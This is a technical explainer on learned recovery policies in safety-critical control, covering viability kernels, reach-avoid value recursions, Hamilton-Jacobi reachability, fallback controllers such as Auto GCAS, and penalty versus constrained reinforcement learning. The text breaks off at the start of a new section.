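# Learning Recovery Policies That Return a Safety-Critical System to Its Specification

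## What is a recovery policy?

In robotics and control engineering, a recovery policy is a learned controller whose only aim is to bring a machine back to conditions in which its safety rules hold, or to keep it there when it is about to leave. These rules make up the specification, a precise statement of what the system must always avoid, maintain or achieve within a time limit. Most of the time, a second controller, called the task policy, does the machine's ordinary work, such as driving to a destination or lifting a carton out of a fridge. When the task policy's next moves would lead to a broken rule, the recovery policy takes over, and it gives control back once the danger has passed.

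Engineers have built fallbacks of this kind by hand for decades. A fallback designed by an engineer or derived from control theory is called a backup controller. A recovery policy does the same job, but an algorithm learns it from data.

### States, actions and learning

The state of a system is the set of numbers that affect what happens next. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state can be just the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. An action is what the controller chooses at each moment, which for this car is how hard to brake. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this car to explain its theory. The controller acts ten times a second, so at each step the distance shrinks by a tenth of the speed, and the speed changes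 by a tenth of the acceleration.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. "Brake fully whenever the obstacle is closer than 50 metres" is a policy, and so is a neural network that computes a braking level from distance and speed.

Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a policy by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Training is usually divided into episodes, separate attempts that end at a goal, a time limit or a failure. Many algorithms also train a critic, a function that estimates how much reward will follow an action. A safety critic instead estimates the probability of a future violation.

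The reward measures how well a policy performs its task, which may have nothing to do with safety. In Yang and colleagues' braking task, the reward is minus the square of the deceleration, which encourages the car to brake as gently as it can. A policy trained on that reward alone would never brake, so it would hit the obstacle and still receive the maximum reward. Safety therefore has to be a separate condition that the distance to the obstacle must not fall below zero at any future step.

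This setting is formally a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ, μ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, and μ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. RL looks for the policy with the largest expected return, which is the average of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … over the runs that the policy produces. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) adds a safety constraint to the MDP. It defines a function C(s) that equals 1 in states that violate the constraint and 0 elsewhere, and requires the discounted probability of ever reaching a violating state to stay below a threshold.

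### A car that has to stop

Suppose the car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). With a constant deceleration a, a car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a), so this one needs at least 400/10 = 40 metres. Whether it can stop in time therefore depends on how far away the obstacle is.

| Distance to obstacle | Braking needed to stop in time | What full braking achieves | Kind of state |
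|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.3 m/s² | stops with 20 m to spare | comfortable |
| 45 m | 4.4 m/s² | stops with 5 m to spare | near violation, recoverable |
| 30 m | 6.7 m/s², more than the brakes can give | hits the obstacle at 10 m/s | unrecoverable |
| 0 m | none would help | nothing | violating |

At 45 metres the car has 5 metres more than it needs to stop, which it covers in a quarter of a second at 20 m/s. If the task policy coasts for longer than that, no controller can prevent the crash. At 30 metres the car has not yet hit anything or broken any rule, but every action open to it ends in a collision. Even under full braking, it crashes two seconds later.

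The states at 60, 45 and 30 metres all belong to the safe set, which contains the states that break no rule at this moment. Only the states at 60 and 45 metres belong to the specification-compliant region, where the rule holds and can continue to hold. A recovery policy has to aim for this smaller region because a system can be in the safe set and still be unable to avoid breaking the rule later.

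Looking a short way ahead is not enough to guarantee safety. Yang and colleagues ran a planning controller that checked for collisions over the next five steps (half a second) and otherwise braked as little as possible. By the fourth step it was braking at full force, but the crash was already unavoidable.

The example is common in the field. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety monitors, describes a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall and calls such states "inevitable collision" states. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (November 2026) still used emergency braking to test a learning method, with simulated runs at maximum braking to mark the boundary of the safe states.

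An older set of names covers all four rows of the table. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) divides states into safe, critical and supercritical, and calls a transition fatal when it does the damage. The paper's test case is a simulated gas turbine, in which a high fuel setting gives more power but also causes a humming in the combustion chamber that can wreck the machine. When the fuel setting, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5, a loud enough hum grows at every step, and the controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 per step. A turbine can therefore have a good current reward when it is already too late to prevent the damage. The slow fuel valve limits recovery in the same way as the car's weak brakes.

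"Critical", as Hans and colleagues use it, does not quite match "near violation". A state is critical if at least one available action could lead directly to a fatal transition or a supercritical state, so the label depends on how often the controller chooses an action. If the controller decides every half second, the car at 45 metres is in a critical state, because half a second without brakes would leave it 35 metres away. If it decides every tenth of a second, the state still counts as safe, because the worst single action would leave the car 43 metres away. A near-violation state, by contrast, is one from which the current task policy will soon cause a violation if it continues, so the same state can be near violation under a reckless task policy but not under a careful one.

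### Violations that end the run and violations that can be repaired

A collision cannot be undone. Thananjeyan and colleagues model this by assuming that an episode ends at the first violation, which is realistic for many robot tasks. In their example, a robot tips over a carton of milk, and learning stops until a person has mopped up. When a violation cannot be undone, recovery can only mean prevention, so a recovery policy must act before the violation occurs.

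Other rules can be met again after they are broken. A car that has drifted over a lane boundary can steer back, and one that is too close to the lorry ahead can slow down until the gap is large enough. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) give an example from drones, whose autopilot software lets operators set a geofence (a virtual fence around forbidden airspace), an operating boundary and a minimum altitude. They flew a drone at 30 metres with a minimum altitude of 25 metres, then corrupted its gyroscope readings, which sent it into a nosedive. An existing fault-tolerant controller stopped the fall before the drone hit the ground, but the drone then flew on at 15 metres and the controller did not make it climb back. By the usual standard of the time, the recovery had succeeded because the drone had not crashed. Under a false GPS signal, the same controller again avoided an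 immediate crash, but the drone crossed both its geofence and its operating boundary.

For a rule like the altitude floor, recovery may mean repair, where the system has left the specification-compliant region and must return to it. If a flight was never supposed to go below 25 metres and does, it has permanently broken that rule, so a recovery policy can only restore compliance from then on, sometimes by a deadline.

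A repairable violation can also lead to a permanent one. The floor exists because there may be trees and masts below it, so every second at 15 metres raises the chance of an irreparable crash. A violation can be permanent even if nothing breaks. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) includes a simulated task in which a robot learning to push a puck can knock it out of the workspace. The episode continues, but the robot has no way to get the puck back. A violation is repairable if some sequence of actions leads back to compliance.

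### Taking control and giving it back

A recovery policy is a second policy that works on the same system as the task policy and learns only how to return to the specification-compliant region or stay inside it. At each step, the task policy proposes an action and a monitor checks it. If the action passes, the system executes it. If it fails, the system executes the recovery policy's action instead, and the step counts as an intervention. The monitor may be a safety critic with a threshold, as in the work of Thananjeyan and colleagues, or a shield, a runtime check that blocks any action after which recovery is no longer assured. The recovery policy doesn't need to perform the task well. In *SEVI* (2026), a study of robots that learn on real hardware, it learns only local corrections, using recordings of human operators steering the robot away from near-failure states. The task policy then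 resumes from wherever those corrections lead.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs for giving control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the warning condition clears, while a latched one keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular configuration or a human giving approval. An unlatched design can make control switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out motors and alarms passengers.

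The braking car shows why the release condition matters. Under full braking, its margin (the distance left minus the distance needed to stop) stays at exactly 5 metres, so a rule that waited for a margin of 10 metres would keep the recovery policy in charge until the car stopped. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) uses a better condition. It returns control when the car re-enters the original driving policy's feasible set, which is the set of states from which that policy stays safe forever without intervention.

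Suppose the task policy brakes in good time but never harder than 4 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it can stop in time if the obstacle is 60 metres away but not if it is 45 metres away. If a recovery policy takes over at 45 metres and brakes fully, after about 1.2 seconds the car is travelling at 14.1 m/s and is 25 metres from the obstacle. Braking at 4 m/s² is then just enough, and the task policy can finish the stop. In practice a designer would keep the recovery policy in control a little longer, because a handover on the exact boundary leaves no margin for a wet road or a late sensor reading.

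### From fallback controllers to learned recovery

The practice of guarding a capable controller with a dependable one comes from control engineering. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented a method for replacing a running plant's control software without risking the plant, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". The new controller can take any action as long as the system stays within the range that the old, simple one can stabilise. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller backed by a second one based on control laws from the Boeing 747, by then in service for more than 25 years.

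The best-known backup controller, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots and went onto F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to fly into the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. On its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. According to the trade magazine Aviation Week, the US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers will get the system next.

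The designers of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking control from them. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they could no longer bear to wait. From their timing, the engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy anyone if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Every later recovery policy must also balance the risk of interfering too early against the risk of acting too late to recover.

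Auto GCAS can rely on one fixed manoeuvre because engineers know how an F-16 flies and because climbing is nearly always the right response. Learning the fallback makes sense for a robot arm that works from camera images of a cluttered table, because it has no such manoeuvre and nobody can write down its dynamics with much confidence.

In 2008, Hans and colleagues trained a "backup policy" for their turbine to maximise the lowest reward still to come, where ordinary RL maximises the sum. They learned it from only 324 recorded steps by a teacher. It let the system explore without damage, although the system explored less of the turbine's range than it could with a hand-written fallback. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a reset policy that returns a robot to its starting position and blocks actions it could not undo. Safety often doesn't require a full return to the start. In 2020,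 Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a recovery policy alongside the task policy to return the system only to the nearest safe states.

Later work covers richer safety rules and existing task policies. *RECREG* (2026) trains the task and recovery policies together under a shield, for safety rules that concern sequences of events as well as single states. Guan and Li leave an existing driving model unchanged and train only a correction, which is active only outside the model's feasible set. This cut safety incidents by 48% in simulated city driving.

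## From which states can a system still be brought back?

Guan and Li's correction acts only in states that the original driving model cannot handle alone but from which the car can still return. Finding those states requires some definitions from control theory. Engineers write x for the state, u for the action and f for the dynamics, so the next state is f(x, u). They also use a margin function h(x), which is positive or zero while the rule holds and negative during a violation. For the braking car, h is the distance to the obstacle.

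### How the sets nest

The safe set C contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. The feasible set F of a policy π contains the states from which π alone keeps h(x) ≥ 0 forever, and the viability kernel K contains those from which at least one controller can do so. If the specification says that the system must always avoid something, K is the specification-compliant region.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a recoverable set for a particular policy, a time T and a target set. The recoverable set contains the states from which that policy keeps the system inside C until time T and has it in the target set at time T. The largest recoverable set contains every state from which at least one controller can do this.

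The table applies these definitions to the car at 20 m/s. As before, the task policy brakes in good time but never harder than 4 m/s², and the target of recovery is its feasible set F.

| Set | Condition for membership | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set C | h ≥ 0 now | 0 m |
| Viability kernel K | some controller can keep h ≥ 0 for ever | 40 m |
| Recoverable set, no time limit | some controller can reach F with h ≥ 0 all the way | 40 m |
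| Recoverable set, 1 second | the same, within 1 second | 45.6 m |
| Feasible set F | the task policy alone keeps h ≥ 0 for ever | 50 m |

Each set contains all the sets below it. A state that can reach F must belong to K, because the task policy keeps the car safe once it gets there. But a car that starts in K may be unable to reach F. In a simulated highway scenario, Guan and Li found states on a slip road where a car could stay safe indefinitely but could not get back to the region that its original policy handled.

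F makes a good target because a car that follows the task policy from inside F never leaves it. F is therefore an invariant set, meaning that whenever x is in the set, so is f(x, π(x)). Kim and colleagues call a set controlled invariant if some controller, not necessarily the current one, can keep the system inside it. Within C, F is the largest invariant set of the task policy, and K is the largest controlled invariant set. A much smaller controlled invariant set consists of the states where the car is stopped short of the obstacle, since a controller can keep the car there by holding the brakes on. With a small invariant target like this one, a longer T gives a larger recoverable set, because the backup controller has time to bring the car in from further away.

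Calling a state "recoverable" therefore means little without the target, the time allowed and the controller. Take the car at 45 metres:

- With F as the target, full braking succeeds after about 1.2 seconds. If the target is a stop with 10 metres to spare, no controller can reach it, since even full braking leaves only 5.
- If the specification allows one second for recovery, the car misses the deadline by about a fifth of a second.
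- A backup controller that brakes at a constant 4.5 m/s² also gets the car back into F, but takes about three seconds. One that manages only 4.2 m/s² needs 47.6 metres to stop and hits the obstacle.

If the target is chosen carelessly, a system can count as recovered when it is about to fail. With a target of "at least 10 metres from the obstacle", a car 10 metres away and approaching at 20 m/s would count as recovered half a second before it crashed. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) study the reach-avoid set, the states from which some controller can reach a target without failing on the way. They note that this set can include states where failure is unavoidable afterwards. An engineer also can't find the set by intersecting the states that can reach the target with the states that can avoid failure. A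 car at a permanently red light belongs to both, because it can cross the junction or obey the light, but it is outside the reach-avoid set because it can't cross without running the light.

Disturbances shrink all of these sets except C. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, count a state as viable only if a controller can keep the system safe from there, whatever disturbance an adversary chooses. If a wet patch might at any moment cut the car's maximum braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the viability kernel at 20 m/s begins at 50 metres instead of 40.

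### The safety value

Membership of K is a yes-or-no matter, but a learning algorithm works better with a number that changes gradually from state to state. The usual choice is the smallest margin the system will ever have under the best possible control:

V(x) = max over controllers of min{h(x₀), h(x₁), h(x₂), …}, where x₀ = x.

V(x) is zero or more exactly when x belongs to K. To turn this into a step-by-step rule, split the future into now and later. The current margin h(x) is fixed whatever the controller does. The smallest margin from the next state onwards is, at best, V of that next state, and the controller chooses the next state through u. The smaller of the two numbers is the answer:

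V(x) = min{h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

The same formula also gives the safest controller, which in every state takes the action that leads to the largest V. *CrossSafe* (2026), a study of safety filters meant to work across different robots, uses the recursion and the controller in this form.

The car's safest action is always full braking, which gives V = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s, V is 20 metres at a distance of 60 metres, 5 metres at 45 and −10 metres at 30. The negative value means the car would need another 10 metres to stop before the obstacle.

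To evaluate one fixed controller π, replace the best action with the one π takes:

V^π(x) = min{h(x), V^π(f(x, π(x)))}.

For the task policy that brakes at 4 m/s², the three values become 10, −5 and −20 metres. No controller can do better than the best one, so V^π never exceeds V, and every state with V^π ≥ 0 lies in K.

*Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (Zheng, Sood and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the states with V^π(x) ≥ 0 form a safe, invariant set. V^π(x) is the smaller of h(x) and V^π of the next state, so if V^π(x) ≥ 0, both are at least zero. The current state is therefore safe, because h(x) ≥ 0, and the next state is also in the set. The same argument applies to every later state.

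They used this value to fix the short-sighted planning that made Yang and colleagues' five-step controller crash. In simulation, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to get past an obstacle at 1.5 m/s with a planner that looked only 0.2 seconds ahead, or about 30 centimetres. A neural network estimated V^π for a slower, more careful backup controller at the end of each candidate plan, and the planner rejected plans with estimates below zero unless every plan failed its checks. Training penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. The robot never collided in 50 trials, and it kept a clearance of 2 centimetres in 98% of them. A planner that looked five times as far ahead without this estimate collided in 58% of trials and needed much more computing time.

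### The reach-avoid recursion

A controller that maximises V keeps the system safe, but it may never return the system to where the task policy can take over. Recovery needs a value that also rewards reaching the target. Let k be the smallest number of steps in which any controller can bring the system from x to the target without a failure. For a discount β between 0 and 1, let G(x) = β^k, or 0 if there is no safe route.

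In the target k is 0, so G is 1. Elsewhere, the first step of a shortest route leaves k − 1 steps to go, and β^k is β times β^(k−1). This gives the recursion that Guan and Li use:

- G(x) = 1 if x is in the target
- G(x) = 0 if x is a failure
- G(x) = β × max over u of G(f(x, u)) otherwise.

As an example, six states lie in a line, numbered 0 to 5, where state 0 is failure and state 5 is the target. From states 2, 3 and 4 the controller can move one place either way, but from state 1 every action leads to state 0. With β = 0.9, G starts at 1 in state 5 and 0 everywhere else, and the recursion repeatedly updates all the states at once.

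On the first sweep, state 4 gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the second, state 3 has neighbours with values 0 and 0.9, so it gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On the third, state 2 has neighbours state 1, with value 0, and state 3, with value 0.81. The larger value gives state 2 a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. State 1 stays at 0.9 × 0 = 0, and a fourth sweep leaves all the values unchanged.

The table adds the safety value V for comparison, with a margin h equal to the state's number minus one half. The assumption is that the system stays in state 0 or state 5 once it gets there.

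| State | Moves available | Margin h | Safety value V | Reach-avoid value G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (failure) | none | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | to 0 only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | to 1 or 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.729 |
| 3 | to 2 or 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| 4 | to 3 or 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 (target) | none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Like the car at 30 metres, state 1 has a positive margin but no way back. A badly designed controller that moves right from state 2 and left from state 3 would alternate between them for ever. It would never fail, so both states are in its feasible set. But it would also never reach the target, so its reach-avoid value is 0 in both states, although a better controller would get there in two or three steps.

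A threshold on G limits how many steps the system can take to return to the target. On the line, requiring G ≥ 0.8 admits only states within two steps of the target. Guan and Li train with a discount of 0.99 and start their correction only if the estimated G is at least 0.1. If the estimate were exact, this would mean a return within about 230 steps.

Discounting doesn't change which states count as recoverable, since β^k is above zero for any finite k. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding result for fixed policies, using expected values instead of guaranteed outcomes. However, discounting can make distant recoveries hard to detect. At β = 0.9, a state 100 steps from the target has a value of about 0.00003, which a neural network can easily misestimate as zero. When the dynamics are random, such a discounted value can also serve as a lower bound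 on the probability of arriving safely, as in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The discount also ensures that the calculation converges to the right answer. If two guesses for G differ by at most ε, they differ by at most βε after one sweep. This property is called contraction, and it means that repeated sweeps bring every starting guess closer to the same solution.

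The recursion for V has no such factor, and it can have false solutions. For example, if V = −10 in every state on the line, the right-hand side becomes min{h(x), −10}, which is −10 everywhere, so the equation holds even though states 2 to 5 are safe. Sweeps that start from V = h avoid these false solutions. A neural network starts from random numbers, so it needs a recursion with only one solution.

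### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Control theorists computed safety values like V before anyone learned them from data. Real machines move continuously, and as the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves this equation numerically and takes the states where V ≥ 0 as the viability kernel. If disturbances matter, the equation describes a game in which the controller tries to raise the smallest margin and an opponent tries to lower it.

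The method is accurate enough for small systems to serve as the reference. Kim and colleagues use it to compute the true boundary for a point mass moving in a plane, a system with two position and two velocity variables, and compare the safe sets of three runtime safety methods against that boundary.

A solver typically stores V on a regular grid across the whole state space, and the grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With N points per variable and n variables, it has N^n points. At 100 points per variable, the braking car needs 10,000 points. A spacecraft that moves and tilts in a plane has six variables (two coordinates, an angle and their rates of change), so it needs a trillion points, or four terabytes at four bytes each. A coarser grid doesn't help for long, because 18 variables need 10¹⁸ points even at 10 points per variable. Hsu and colleagues put the practical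 limit at about five continuous variables. Even within that limit, engineers usually compute the solution in advance and store it for the machine to look up.

### Learning the same values from samples

Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and returns an estimate of V. It updates the estimate only at states that the system visits, so it needs no stored value for every combination of variables. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made this possible by adding a discount γ to the safety recursion:

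V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

One can read this as the episode having a probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. If it ends, only the current margin counts. The new recursion is a contraction, so it has a single solution, which approaches the true V as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against analytic and numerical solutions and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) builds on the same discounting.

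With discounting, the sign of the value is no longer reliable. For the doomed car at 30 metres, with ten decisions a second and γ = 0.9, the discounted value is about +16 metres instead of −10, so the car appears safe. The crash is 20 steps away, and the formula gives most of its weight to the first ten. At γ = 0.99 the value is −5.8, which has the correct sign. In practice, engineers raise γ towards 1 during training, though this weakens the contraction that makes training stable.

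For reach-avoid problems, discounting errs in the safer direction. Hsu and colleagues add a second margin for the target and discount in the same way. They prove that, for any γ below 1, the resulting set contains only states from which the system can reach the target safely, and that the set grows towards the full reach-avoid set as γ approaches 1. The error is in the safer direction because ending an episode before the system arrives counts as failure, whereas in a problem where the only goal is to avoid failure, an early end counts as success because nothing has gone wrong yet.

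El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep both the contraction and the correct sign by discounting the future margins themselves. In discrete steps, the avoidance version of their idea is

V(x) = min{h(x), γ × max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

Multiplying a negative margin by a positive number leaves it negative, so a future crash still produces a negative value. For the car at 30 metres with γ = 0.9, the value is about −0.4, which is small but correctly negative. The false solution of −10 on the six-state line also disappears, because γ × (−10) is −9, not −10. In tests on systems with two and three variables, the learned values closely matched the Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

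This version has a different drawback. Along a safe run, the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so over an unlimited future every viable state gets a value of exactly 0, whether the car has 5 metres to spare or 500. The network then has to distinguish zero from slightly negative numbers. El-Hajj and colleagues also leave open whether the calculation still converges when a neural network stores the values.

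### How far off the learned values are

Hsu and colleagues measured how often their networks predicted a safe arrival that the learned policy then failed to achieve. The rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated constant-speed cars with different turning limits, 20% for a lunar lander with six state variables, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. Exact discounted values would never give such a false prediction, so the errors come mainly from the neural approximation.

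In a simpler test with a moving point, a policy trained on ordinary rewards, with a reward for arrival and a penalty for failure, did well only when the penalty was large enough. With two thin obstacles in the way, policies trained on such rewards failed to steer around them when starting from the central region, while the reach-avoid policy succeeded from almost every starting point.

A simulator can catch many of the false predictions. Before relying on a state, Hsu and colleagues simulate the learned policy from there and check whether it arrives safely. If the simulator is accurate, this check removes all false successes, regardless of the network's quality. It also rules out some recoverable states, since a poor policy may fail where a better one would succeed.

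The pursuit game exposed a weakness in this check. One car, the attacker, tried to reach a target while the other, the defender, tried to catch it, and both followed learned policies in the simulation. The researchers then tried tens of thousands of other action sequences for the defender and found that it could stop the attacker in 33% of the sampled states from which the simulated attack had succeeded. A successful recovery in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the system can recover in practice if the real disturbances are worse than the simulated ones.

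Another source of error is that information spreads slowly. On the six-state line, each sweep carried the target's value back by only one state. If a humanoid robot will fall 100 time steps after a push, information about the fall must travel back through all 100 steps, and every intermediate estimate adds error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, therefore train on the worst margin observed over a random number of steps, nominally 100 on average, and only sometimes add the network's own estimate of what follows.

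They tested this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, by estimating whether a given walking policy would keep the robot balanced. In simulation on flat ground, the one-step method of Fisac and colleagues classed as safe 49.31% of the states that led to a loss of balance. The longer horizon cut this to 0.21%. A horizon averaging two steps gave 31.91%, which suggests that most of the gain came from looking further ahead.

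The improvement was smaller on the real robot, from 45.21% to 20.31%, so about a fifth of the states that led to a loss of balance were still classified as safe. In a second hardware test, where the robot had to avoid balls thrown by people, the rate fell from 72.20% to 30.54%. In the hardware balance test, the two-step horizon did slightly better than the long one, at 18.77%. Chen and colleagues suggest that long horizons learned in simulation depend on the future being predictable, which it rarely is for a real robot with noisy sensors.

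## How does a recovery policy differ from one policy trained for both task and safety?

A learned value can show that a system is about to become unable to return to its specification, but a policy still has to act on that warning. An engineer can train a recovery policy for those moments alone, or train one policy on both the task and the safety rule and leave it in control throughout. The second option needs only one network and avoids handovers.

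| | One policy for task and safety | Separate recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | earn reward, minus a penalty for violations or within a limit on them | return to the specification-compliant region or stay in it, whatever the task reward |
| States visited in training | wherever its attempts at the task lead | near-violation states and the ways back from them |
| Data | whole runs of the task, with rewards and violations | short stretches that start near trouble and end in return or failure |
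| Time in control | every step | interventions only |
| Stopping condition | the end of the task | arrival in the target region |

As a single policy trained for both task and safety becomes safer, it visits near-violation states less often, so its new training data contain fewer examples of recovering from them. A recovery policy is deliberately trained in those states. But it learns nothing about the task as a whole, so it cannot, for example, plan a car's route to avoid a dangerous junction, which a single policy can do.

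### What a crash should cost

The simplest single-policy method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward after each violation. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for taking a shortcut, where it crashes on 2% of trips, and 8 for taking a longer route, where it never crashes. With a penalty of P per crash, the shortcut's average reward is 10 − 0.02P, which is more than 8 whenever P is below 100. Even with a penalty of 50, five times the shortcut's reward, the best policy takes the shortcut every time.

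The threshold is the difference in reward divided by the difference in crash risk, so it changes from task to task. If the reward for the longer route is 5 instead of 8, the penalty has to exceed 250. If better tyres cut the crash risk on the shortcut to 0.5%, the penalty has to exceed 400, even though the robot is safer.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty that works for every task in a given environment, as long as the rewards stay between known limits R_min and R_max. The reward for entering an unsafe state must be lower than both R_min and

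(R_min − R_max) × D / C.

D is the largest average number of steps any policy can take to finish. C is the smallest difference that changing the policy can make to the probability of finishing safely, measured in the state where that change matters most. If each of the robot's routes counts as one step, D is 1 and C is 0.02, so the formula gives −2 × 1/0.02 = −100. Longer tasks raise D, and randomness lowers C, so both require a larger penalty. Calculating D and C exactly would require knowing how every possible policy behaves, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty from its own value function while it learns.

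A delay between the unsafe action and the violation raises the required penalty further. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models a violation as permanent, with the agent stuck in the unsafe state and receiving −p at every later step. The safe action must score higher even if it earns the minimum reward r_min forever and the unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps before the violation. This requires p to exceed (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this threshold is 0.1 if the violation follows within 10 steps, 1.7 within 100 steps and 151 within 500.

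A penalty that is too large can keep the policy from learning the task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot collected the reward but incurred very high safety costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept those costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

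### Limits instead of penalties

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives each step a cost separate from its reward, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the expected return J(π) while keeping the expected total cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. An engineer can often choose d more easily than a penalty because d has a direct meaning, such as one crash per hundred trips.

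With that limit, the delivery robot does best by taking the shortcut on half of its trips. It then earns 9 on average and crashes on 1% of trips. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so it doesn't rule out any particular crash. For this reason, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues consider CMDPs unsuitable for systems where a single failure is catastrophic (*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, 2025).

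The usual way to solve a CMDP is Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the limit back into a penalty but adjusts the penalty automatically. The policy maximises J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ is a number called the multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)}.

The learning rate η sets how fast λ changes. When the cost is above the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

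Suppose the robot starts with λ = 5 and η = 1,000. The shortcut's crash rate is 0.01 above the limit, so λ rises by 10 per round. The robot takes the shortcut for the first ten rounds, until λ reaches 105. It then switches to the longer route, its crash rate drops to zero, and λ falls to 95, which makes the shortcut attractive again. From then on, the robot alternates between the two routes. Its average crash rate while alternating meets the limit, but the correction came ten rounds late and the behaviour never settles. Neural networks change more gradually, but Lagrangian methods are known for the same lag and swings.

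Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to avoid the lag. CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update instead of carrying one over from the previous round. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within d and stay close to the old policy. The new policy must stay close because the predictions come from data that the old policy collected. CPO measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as two probability distributions move apart, and requires it to average no more than a small number δ.

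For an exact solution of this problem, they prove that the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected cost. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is empty once ε is above about 0.07.

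CPO did much better in simulation than its bound suggests. On the simplest tasks, it held the average cost almost exactly at the limit. A Lagrangian method usually ended up within the limit too, but sometimes exceeded it during training. On the four-legged robot task, the Lagrangian method kept the cost roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In most of the tasks, Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO.

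### Two meanings of "recovery"

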